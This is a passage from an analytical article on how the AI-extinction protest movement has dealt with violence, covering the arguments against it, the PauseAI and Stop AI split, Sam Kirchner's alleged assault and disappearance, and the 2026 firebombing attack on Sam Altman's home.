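Yudkowsky argues that because violence would fail, there is no need for a "weird upsetting conversation" about whether it would be right if it succeeded. According to one commenter, some readers still asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. Yudkowsky said he had not claimed that, and pointed to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that what they want to do serves the greater good, so someone who concludes that a particular killing is justified should suspect their own reasoning and keep to the rule against killing.

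Yudkowsky has not always sounded so firm. Torres quotes his answer when asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan virus laboratory in 2019. Discussing an imaginary trip in a time machine, Yudkowsky put the odds that the laboratory had caused the pandemic at roughly 50% and wrote, "If I can do it secretly, I probably do". He said that if people were going to see it, the bombing would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AI. He added that he could think of better uses for a time machine. Still, critics like Torres are worried because his stated objection to doing it openly was strategic.

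Others start from the moral objection. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, another response to the attack on Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He sensibly explains that so many people argue it won't work because that is less obvious than its immorality, which almost everyone already accepts. But a commenter on *Only Law* wrote that a long argument about effectiveness can make listeners uneasy, because someone who needs a clever reason not to kill might later find one to do it.

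nablatheta separates the plain moral rule against terrorism from a practical reason and a reason based on the social contract. The practical reason is that terrorism tends to fail, largely because the public punishes causes that use it. The social-contract reason is that everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one. Some of them are right, but if all of them used violence, nobody could settle disputes by argument, and might would take the place of evidence. An answer on LessWrong put a similar thought more personally, warning that people who openly advocate violence are telling their opponents that it is acceptable to attack them too.

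If someone found an act of violence that really would prevent extinction, the arguments that rivals would carry on or that a treaty would become less likely would no longer apply. Anyone who had rejected violence for those reasons alone would have no objection left, but Mowshowitz's position would not change. The social-contract argument would still apply, since a society in which people kill for causes they are sure of is dangerous even when one of them is right. So would the argument from self-deception, since nearly everyone who thinks they have found such an act is mistaken.

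Few people, however, would keep to an absolute rule against violence if they truly knew that harming one person was the only way to save 8 billion, and some philosophers who believe in strict moral rules make an exception for catastrophes of that size. But the exception requires knowing that the act would work and that nothing else would, and someone guessing how AI companies and two superpowers will respond to an attack doesn't know that. The strategic arguments against violence therefore still matter to people whose objection is moral, because those arguments show how far the actual situation is from one in which the exception might apply.

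Strategic reasons against violence are weaker on their own. A commenter who had reviewed research on protest was only 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work. If everyone's lives are at stake, a fanatic could use the remaining 20% chance to justify violence.

### If the law refuses to act

A commenter on *Only Law* asked, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" The commenter thought big technology companies had enough money to sabotage any effective measure, and asked whether any fundamental principle makes non-state violence always wrong.

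One reply was that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, the answer is extinction, hopefully with some dignity. Another was that people who can't win a vote are even less likely to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which would protect AI development if they saw it as a military priority. Both replies are about what would happen and don't give the principle the commenter asked for. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an absolute one. In 2023 he wrote that unlawful force is not always wrong and that "You can make a case for John Brown", the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to try to start a slave revolt.

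Brown's case also differs from the one against AI labs in that enslaved people could not vote, sue or publish, while people who fear AI can do all three. Another commenter suggested that political violence is useful only where people have no other way to bring about change, such as elections. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky from the same month, asks how anyone expects to get a law like his without a political movement behind it. If lawmakers have not acted, a campaigner in a democracy can try to replace them. ControlAI's bill had not yet reached Parliament when the commenter asked the question. Parliament may still act too late, but that is different from refusing to hear campaigners.

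Other dissenters defended delay. One argued that closing Google's AI lab might give the world months to pass laws or make progress on alignment, and that local efforts could add up. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky, who is too quick to say that stopping one lab achieves nothing. But it supports lawful local action better than violence, because an attack repels allies whom a state law could attract. Extra months also lower the chance of extinction only if people use them well, and violence would damage the cooperation that the necessary laws and research depend on.

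The hardest case came from a longtime LessWrong reader and small donor to MIRI, in a comment on nablatheta's post. The reader imagined somebody who thinks that international cooperation is hopeless and the end is close. That person would expect no treaty that an attack could endanger. They would think an attack might give their loved ones another month or two of ordinary life, and a lecture about democratic institutions would seem irrelevant to them.

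The formula only partly answers this, because the benefit is extra time, not a better chance of survival. There is no guarantee that an attack would gain even a month, and frightened labs might speed up. The imagined attacker would also have to be sure that cooperation was hopeless, since any remaining chance of a treaty is worth far more than a month. Beyond that, the objection has to be moral, because the victims have families who want that month too. The reader saw more honour in refusing violence, but thought that reaching that conclusion took "a bunch of extra steps" that do not follow from the fear of AI.

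## How disputes over tactics divided PauseAI and Stop AI

For most of his time as a campaigner, Sam Kirchner said in public that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends say they believed him. Then, in November 2025, he allegedly punched a colleague at Stop AI, the group he had co-founded, and gave up on nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him. PauseAI US had also expelled him the year before, but that dispute was only about whether to break the law.

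### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and Kirchner held a joint protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco campus. Kirchner was then running social media accounts and organising protests under the name "No AGI". PauseAI US later said that it had done most of the organising and that the protest followed its usual strict rules. Under those rules, the group consults the authorities and the building's security staff, has a volunteer make sure nobody blocks the pavement, and rejects signs that might seem to hint at violence, for instance by showing blood.

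Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to go further and chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, and the two men founded Stop AI later that year. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out".

Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd, bonded over the idea of civil resistance. They found PauseAI too genteel, and Stop AI took ideas from *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), in which the political scientist Gene Sharp catalogued tactics such as sit-ins, obstruction and seeking imprisonment. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner said PauseAI might look radical "amongst AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and he said the same of stopping AGI altogether.

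Both sides therefore agree on what they fell out over. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since. Stop AI also went on to quarrel with much of the wider AI safety world. Besides the disruption of the effective altruism conference in February 2025, Transformer describes a protester shouting at an event with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that April, and attacks on Yudkowsky on social media. Both men had spent years warning about the same danger as Stop AI. By the autumn of 2025, Stop AI had few allies who could have calmed an argument among its members.

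### One founder leaves and the message changes

In a press release of 24 July 2025, Stop AI (2025) listed Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen as co-founders. Reichstadter's involvement ended about a month later. UnHerd says he left "amid internal disputes", while Stop AI has since said it removed him. Neither explains what the disputes were about.

Stop AI and some reporters continued to link Reichstadter to the group after the break. In its invitation to a press conference that November, Stop AI still presented him as one of its defendants in the blockade case. KQED called him a member in December, and Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated" with the group in 2026. The reporters may have had outdated information, but membership in such an informal group may also be hard to define.

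On 28 October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who had joined only that year. The group's banners had carried slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall felt obliged to warn people but thought they "shut down" when they got too scared. He also wanted to show them that a better future was still possible. Kirchner preferred the gloomier message. Hall later said he thought the change had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

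### The week of 16 November 2025

On Sunday 16 November, Stop AI met to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner objected to the wording of its message. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, another organiser, say Kirchner was so upset that the meeting fell apart. He left, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone.

That evening, by Hall's account, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money was for, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. Hall later showed a journalist his discharge form. The journalist could not reach Kirchner, so this account of the assault comes from Hall.

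On Monday morning Kirchner apologised but seemed torn, Hall said. He was exasperated by the movement's slow progress, did not think nonviolence was working, and said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the police, worried about what he might do, but nothing came of it. According to Stop AI, Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group handled the matter privately for the next few days.

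Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The next day the group announced that it had expelled him. He missed the press conference he was due to give with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. that Friday. He also missed the court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. They called the police again and warned the major AI companies.

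Shortly before 11 a.m., somebody called 911 about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. According to WIRED, a message on the company's internal chat said that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and staff received three photographs of him. Staff were told to remove their badges if they left and to avoid clothes with the company logo. A senior member of the security team said there was no sign of an active threat.

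Accounts differ on how dangerous Kirchner was:

- Stop AI's statement said that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group had not believed that he had one or could get one, and it knew of no specific threat.
- Transformer reported that Hall had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. City Journal similarly reported that Hall had refused to let him buy one with the group's money.
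- WIRED cited a police scanner recording, which alleged that he might already have bought weapons.
- Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices, according to Goldman.

Transformer and City Journal both attributed their stronger version to Stop AI, so it may come from an earlier statement by the group. If not, the two publications may have mistaken Hall's fear for something that had happened. The scanner recording and the reported threats probably come from what callers told the police. Some of those callers may have been Stop AI members, so several of these versions could come from the same few frightened people. City Journal said it was unclear whether the man in the 911 call was Kirchner. None of the accounts describes anyone seeing him with a weapon.

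### The search for Kirchner

In early December the police were still looking for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Hall had by then spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. He was afraid that Kirchner might hurt someone or come to harm himself. Some friends thought Kirchner had probably gone camping.

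He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. There was no sign of his return in July, when the Israeli site ynet covered his disappearance in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026). When Gazetteer SF asked about him at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him. Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch, saying "we really care about you".

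The arrest warrant is for missing the hearing in the blockade case, not for the alleged assault or threats. Kaufmyn stood trial without him.

Members also told SFGATE that their subpoena of Sam Altman failed because Kirchner had missed the hearing about it. That explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete, since the subpoena was still in force after that hearing and the court quashed it only in December.

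### How others reacted

PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and said Stop AI was a completely separate organisation. It also disclosed the joint protest of February 2024, and Transformer mentioned the connection within days. The international PauseAI said it had no affiliation with Kirchner or his group.

Stop AI also disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms", but it addressed him directly at the end of its statement. It said it cared about him, asked him to let people know he was okay, and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

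A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called that slogan "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared the group's co-founder might attack them. The commenter also said that Kirchner's time working on AI issues "in any capacity has to be over", and complained that Stop AI did not seem to agree. Someone else replied that the group presumably meant he hadn't hurt anyone yet. That is a weak defence, given that Hall had gone to hospital. A better one is that it makes sense to tell somebody he can still turn back if you fear he is about to do something irreversible, though the slogan is much harder to defend.

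Others were mainly worried about Kirchner. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote "I hope he's alive" and urged campaigners to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Émile Torres had warned for years that fear of extinction could lead to violence, but had become one of Stop AI's best-known supporters. Torres denounced what Kirchner had allegedly done.

John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner, begged him not to be violent because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". This was a strategic argument, and Kirchner had reportedly just lost faith in nonviolence as a strategy. Sherman was also an awkward person to make the appeal, since he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. The Center for AI Safety had parted with him earlier that year after the remark came to light.

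### Stop AI without its founders

On 14 April 2026, four days after the attack on Altman's home, reporters were again asking about Stop AI. The group posted that Reichstadter and Kirchner had both been "removed" in 2025, that it had always kept to nonviolent activism, and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". The post oversimplified the departures by treating them alike, since Stop AI had reported Kirchner to the police, while Reichstadter continued to appear alongside the group.

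By then Stop AI had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore. Sharing power seems a reasonable precaution after a crisis in which so much had depended on Hall. The group also bans talk of violence on its online forum, and it told a newcomer about the ban months before police accused him of attacking Altman's home.

Kaufmyn told UnHerd that Stop AI had been trying to understand what went wrong with Kirchner and to build a healthier internal culture. Members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group in what they call "regenerative culture", in which activists look after one another. Stop AI had also begun to talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses alongside extinction. Hall wanted to help organise a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that striking would no longer matter.

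Stop AI remained committed to civil disobedience. Sizemore told Goldman that some members were anxious about being linked to the attack on Altman's home, but she thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

### Why Stop AI came apart

In the first split, PauseAI had a clear rule and someone willing to enforce it, which kept its protests lawful. But this also concentrated the people least willing to wait in Stop AI, a much smaller group with fewer controls. Any group that expels its radicals gives up most of its influence over them, though PauseAI was hardly responsible for what they did next, and Stop AI did choose a leader who wanted to tone down its message.

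Stop AI was tiny, with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers at one point, according to figures quoted by Techdirt. KQED reports that it consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and Kirchner had moved from Seattle and stayed in a homeless shelter for four months. After giving up that much, someone who loses an argument about a slogan can feel that he has also lost his friends and his purpose.

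Friendship alone does not explain the break, since PauseAI also wants its volunteers to make friends and feel "at home with a group". Most PauseAI volunteers, though, presumably have jobs and social lives elsewhere. The friendships in Stop AI did some good, because people who knew Kirchner well noticed that he was in trouble and went looking for him. But those friendships may also have made the group slower to treat an alleged assault as more than a private matter.

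Short timelines made compromise harder. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". A gentler message might eventually win more supporters, but people who expect to have so little time may see it as wasting what remains. Kirchner reportedly complained about this lack of speed. Kaufmyn also believed time was short, but she responded by going to jail peacefully.

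The dispute was also about money. Stop AI was a loose group of volunteers, not a registered nonprofit, and on that Sunday evening the decision about its funds seems to have depended on one man refusing another. The amount was probably small, since the group had described itself online as very poor. If any spending had required two people's approval, Hall could have said that the decision was not his alone. That rule might not have prevented the alleged punches, but it would have made him a less obvious target.

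The group also improvised its discipline. Hall, the alleged victim, was its leader, and after the first call to the police led to no action, members relied on Kirchner's promise to admit what he had done. An outside mediator or a safeguarding contact might have separated Kirchner from Hall sooner and got him some help. But rules do not prevent every dispute. PauseAI and PauseAI US have many rules and still fell out in public.

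Kirchner's friends also thought he was worn out. He was facing a criminal trial, and he kept talking about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Kaufmyn could tell that he was "really depressed", but found him too guarded to help. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, another member, had urged him to take a breath and tone things down. As a young woman, she had become deeply depressed when people were indifferent to her protests against nuclear weapons. None of this shows what was going on in Kirchner's mind, and many exhausted activists simply quit.

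### Did the commitment to nonviolence hold?

Stop AI, as an organisation, handled a difficult situation well. Hall refused to hand over the money and, by his account, was beaten for it. Members called the police about a friend, although the same police force had arrested several of them. They also warned companies that they accuse of trying to kill everyone. They named Kirchner publicly, which was bound to hurt the group at a time when its subpoena of Altman had just won it national attention. If Stop AI had rejected violence only to protect its image, it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

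One reason to call Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence fragile is that Kirchner, who broke it, was a founder and had helped define what the group stood for. The group's published arguments for nonviolence were mostly that it works, and Kirchner reportedly abandoned it because he had decided that it didn't.

The founders' language had also been violent. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if AGI developers received treatment proportional to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He was describing what he thought they deserved, not announcing a plan, and his protests since then have been blockades and hunger strikes. Kirchner told Sherman in 2024 that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Prosecution is a lawful remedy, but someone who sees executives as mass murderers may start to consider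 unlawful ones when no prosecutor acts. When Stop AI's new leaders promised nonviolence in "statements" as well as actions, they seemed to recognise that the group's earlier standard for language had been too loose.

The evidence of commitment to nonviolence is stronger for the group than for Kirchner, because the group acted on its principles when doing so required sacrifice. But it was slow to see the danger, and an adviser later wrote of feeling responsible for not having realised that Kirchner might go so far. Kirchner's commitment is harder to judge. He allegedly hit Hall and renounced nonviolence within about a day, then apologised. Later reports contain no accusation that he attacked anyone else, so he may have given up on nonviolence permanently or only for one night.

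## The attacks of 2026 and whether warnings of extinction cause violence

Less than five months after Sam Kirchner disappeared, somebody attacked OpenAI's headquarters and the home of its chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had posted on the forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. His case is now the main example in the debate over whether people who warn of extinction share the blame when a frightened stranger turns violent.

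### The attack and the charges

The most detailed public account is FBI agent Villalobos's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). She alleges that at about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At around 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

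He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer says he "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and lists the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He says he has to set an example "if I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes". The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, urging him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas the same day. If he wrote the document, fear of extinction was at least part of his stated motive, and he wanted others to copy him.

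Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts firebombs as firearms. The heavier California charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home, and carry between 19 years and life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

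Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. The two sides disagree mostly about what he intended and whether he was ill. At his bail hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the prosecutor said he had spent weeks planning, rented a car, bought ammunition and driven from Texas, hoping to kill the people in the house or drive them out and kill them as they left. His lawyers described a 20-year-old with no criminal record who had worked at a pizzeria, become psychotic and started seeing a psychiatrist in February. One of them had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at a house "no matter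 how incompetently", and kept him in jail.

Police also wondered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that a young woman phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and that investigators were still trying to identify her in June. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it would matter if it led police to an accomplice, because nearly everyone in the argument about rhetoric assumes that he acted alone.

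On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can get treatment. His lawyers had sought diversion in June but said they were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At such a hearing, prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Neither the state nor the federal case had reached trial by then.

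### What he told PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes none of them as an explicit call to violence. Moderators warned him about one message they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group, joined no campaigns and came to no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is normal after a ban, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might want them.

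He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote that AI development was "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. On 3 December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The post looks ominous in hindsight, but at the time it could just as easily have come from someone planning peaceful action, such as a petition.

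Stop AI had a shorter encounter with him, according to a post by the group that Goldman quotes. Several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody gave him what the group calls a firm "yes", and he never posted there again.

Both accounts come from organisations with a strong interest in looking blameless. But PauseAI volunteered the warning and the half-finished deletion, which don't help its image, and the police can check the messages. No public evidence suggests that either group encouraged him.

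Reporters also interviewed him for the podcast *The Last Invention* before the attack, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Shootings and killings that people connect with the attack

The gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, does not belong on a list of attacks over AI. The San Francisco Standard reported it as an apparent second attack, but police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. An OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that nobody seemed to have targeted his house. Mowshowitz, writing soon afterwards, sensibly declined to draw conclusions from it.

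An earlier shooting in Indianapolis probably belongs among the attacks related to AI, but it may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". Police had not named a suspect or a motive when The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The same article cites the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, which had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. People mostly oppose data centres because of electricity bills and noise, which can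 infuriate them whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

Critics also bring up the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the Bay Area circles where people discuss rationality and AI risk. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt, calls them a "murder cult" of doomers. Some of them had worried about AI, but the killings that prosecutors link to the group seem to have had other causes. The dead include a California landlord who was due to testify against tenants accused of attacking him, and a US border agent who died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. The public charges in those two cases do not allege an attempt to stop AI. The Zizians are poor evidence that fear of extinction leads people to attack AI companies, though they may be evidence that something was wrong in the social world they came from.

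That leaves one attack, plus Kirchner's alleged threats, which is very little material for a theory about what causes violence.

### Whether frightening language radicalises people

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". Kirchner's threats a year later gave her some reason to feel vindicated.

On her account, warnings of extinction can lead to violence even if nobody calls for it. Campaigners, as she describes it, tell young and anxious people that everyone they love will soon die, which makes any sacrifice look small by comparison. The stress of waiting for the end also makes it harder for them to cope with anything else, and a few of them want a purpose badly enough to act. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom", and cited a 2024 documentary in which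 Elmore appears, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*. The title is close to Moreno-Gama's line about midnight, but that may be a coincidence, since people have used a clock near midnight as an image of global catastrophe since the 1940s.

Weiss-Blatt also thinks the warnings are misleading, and her argument depends heavily on this. Even a tiny risk of provoking an attack is reason enough not to warn people about an imaginary danger. But if the danger is real, keeping quiet could lead to far more deaths than any attacker would cause. Two people could therefore agree on how many attacks the warnings cause and still disagree about whether to give them.

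Several powerful people agreed with her after the attack. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite". Gizmodo reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that putting some ideas into the world has consequences. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney prosecuting Moreno-Gama, asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Lehane would presumably like the campaigners to be quieter anyway, since they want his company regulated or closed, but he could still be right.

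Tech Policy Press published a similar argument for less apocalyptic language, citing Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as a precedent. Kaczynski thought modern technology was leading humanity to disaster and mailed bombs to people for nearly 20 years. But he started in 1978, when there was no movement warning about superintelligence, and developed his ideas largely alone in a cabin. If his case shows anything about rhetoric, it is that some people turn to violence without being influenced by campaigners. His manifesto's influence on later extremists is better evidence that rhetoric can encourage violence, though the manifesto defended violence, unlike PauseAI's leaflets.

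Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher who wrote *Stop the Machines*, instead sees the danger in extremists who view technology as a single system in which every part depends on the others. AI brings their fears together because armies use it, employers monitor workers with it, and police can use it to watch demonstrations. They want to destroy the system, so a treaty on large training runs would not satisfy them. Moreno-Gama is hard to classify because his alias suggests a war on all thinking machines, but the document the police found is about extinction, which is the worry of people who want such a treaty.

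Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and he recommended engaging with them. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his telling, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how machines were disrupting their lives. Weiss-Blatt wants campaigners to tone down their message because she thinks it makes people dangerous. Lubrano is more worried about what happens when people are ignored, and he wants everybody else to take the campaigners' message seriously.

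### Which words to give up

Mowshowitz believes that AI will probably kill everyone if it stays on its present course, but he firmly opposes violence and careless talk about it. He asks fellow campaigners to stop calling people at the labs "evil" or "murderers", and to stop saying that the labs brought violence on themselves or that violence is inevitable if the labs are not stopped. He wants campaigners to drop this language even if they think it is accurate.

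He also says that anyone who believes superintelligence would kill everyone should keep saying so, with a probability if they have one, and should feel free to call building it a threat to the existence of humanity. He distinguishes between describing a cause and assigning blame. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" predicts what a machine would do, while "mass murderer" accuses a person, whom someone could find.

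A listener who believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and that Altman is trying to build it, can easily move from the warning to an accusation against him. Campaigners can still avoid giving an unstable person the impression that a whole community has already found Altman guilty and is waiting for somebody to act. That seems worth giving up a few harsh adjectives, particularly as they persuade hardly anyone who does not already agree.

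Mowshowitz thought a statement by Guido Reichstadter after the attack was "quite bad". He considered PauseAI sincere in condemning the attack, but wanted it to take its choice of words more seriously. He disliked its claim to be the peaceful path that prevents such extremes, because he thought this claim risked inflaming the situation for little gain.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement, had already faced a case of this kind when it parted with John Sherman for calling arson at AI labs the "proper reaction". Read charitably, he was trying to convey how bad the danger is, not recruit arsonists. But "proper" expresses approval, and a listener looking for permission could take it that way. The Center was able to dismiss Sherman without retracting anything it had said about extinction, which is some evidence that Mowshowitz's line is workable.

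Sherman also made the documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City*. After Kirchner vanished, Sherman took down the film, which had around 60,000 views, and a 2024 interview with Kirchner called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Removing them may spare some anxious viewers. It also makes it harder to study what the audience heard, although Weiss-Blatt had kept copies of both.

Mowshowitz is equally annoyed with people who want the warnings to stop. He quotes one commentator who said that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence, but who didn't ask whether the idea was true. He also quotes, with approval, an attack on the term "stochastic terrorism", which people use for speech that supposedly makes violence by some unknown person likely. The American left and right have each accused the other of it, and nobody can disprove the accusation. He is mostly right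 about this, but he then tells campaigners to look hard at their messaging if an attacker repeats their phrases. That advice makes sense only if speech can contribute to violence without inciting it, which is roughly what Weiss-Blatt believes.

Critics of the AI industry also face hostility. Mowshowitz cites one prominent critic, Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against him.

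### The labs gave the same warnings

Altman responded to the attack by posting a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer objected that Altman had helped set the tone. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A year earlier, Elon Musk had talked of "summoning the demon". In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on the risks of AI in which he told humanity to wake up.

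Moreno-Gama's manifesto cites Amodei's prediction that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 and his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026). So if frightening forecasts radicalised Moreno-Gama, some came from the head of a frontier lab. If that is a reason for PauseAI to stop mentioning extinction, it is also a reason for Anthropic to stop, which has since warned investors about existential risk in its share prospectus.

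This embarrasses the industry more than it clears the campaigners, since both groups can contribute to the same harm. Amodei's warnings may be more alarming than a protester's, because he is in a position to know. But executives rarely call their rivals murderers, and they offer listeners a reassuring outcome in which a careful company builds AI safely.

Platformer also argues that people are less likely to turn to violence if they think votes and laws can restrain the labs. Altman says AI should be subject to the democratic process, but OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for frontier labs, and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Companies are entitled to lobby, and none of this excuses an attack. But if Lubrano is right about the Luddites, a company that asks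 for calm while fighting most of the rules people propose undermines its own appeal. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

### What evidence could settle the argument

The large number of people who have heard these warnings and hurt nobody rules out any strong version of Weiss-Blatt's claim. Tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in a few weeks of September 2026 alone. Psychologists who study terrorism, notably Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, separate radical opinions from radical action because very few people with extreme views ever act on them, and some people act without having held such views for long.

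A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Warnings that make each listener only slightly more dangerous could still produce an attack if they reach millions of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people take the warnings seriously, and that the warnings double the rate at which such people attack somebody over AI in a given period, from one in 20 million to one in 10 million. The chance of at least one attack then rises from about 39% to 63%. Since an attack would not be very surprising either way, seeing one should shift a fair-minded person's opinion only a little. Measuring the difference would take many more cases.

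Political violence has also become more common for reasons unrelated to AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations. Instagram comments cheering the attack on Altman's home scared Mowshowitz more than any other reaction, and they came from members of the public with no apparent interest in AI safety. A proper comparison would measure whether attacks over AI are rising faster than attacks over other issues.

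Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows whether PauseAI's language shaped Moreno-Gama or he sought out the server because he was already afraid. His tone hardened over time, which is consistent with both explanations. Knowing the order of events would help in his case, and a trial might establish when he first came to fear extinction, what he was reading, when he fell ill and when he began to plan.

If he was psychotic, as his lawyers say, warnings about AI could still have influenced the attack, because delusions often draw on ideas that are widely discussed at the time. Illness might explain why he attacked anyone, while the warnings explain why he chose Altman. In that case, if the movement had been quieter, he might have attacked someone else instead.

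### Whether lawful groups divert people or recruit them

PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not PauseAI exists, and that without peaceful movements they would be isolated and desperate, and nobody would urge restraint. The theory is plausible, but this case does not support it well. Moreno-Gama found two groups that offered lawful or at least nonviolent things to do, and apparently did none of them. He is also a poor example of recruitment by these groups. PauseAI warned him, Stop AI refused to let him discuss violence, and Elmore says Moreno-Gama got no further toward becoming a volunteer.

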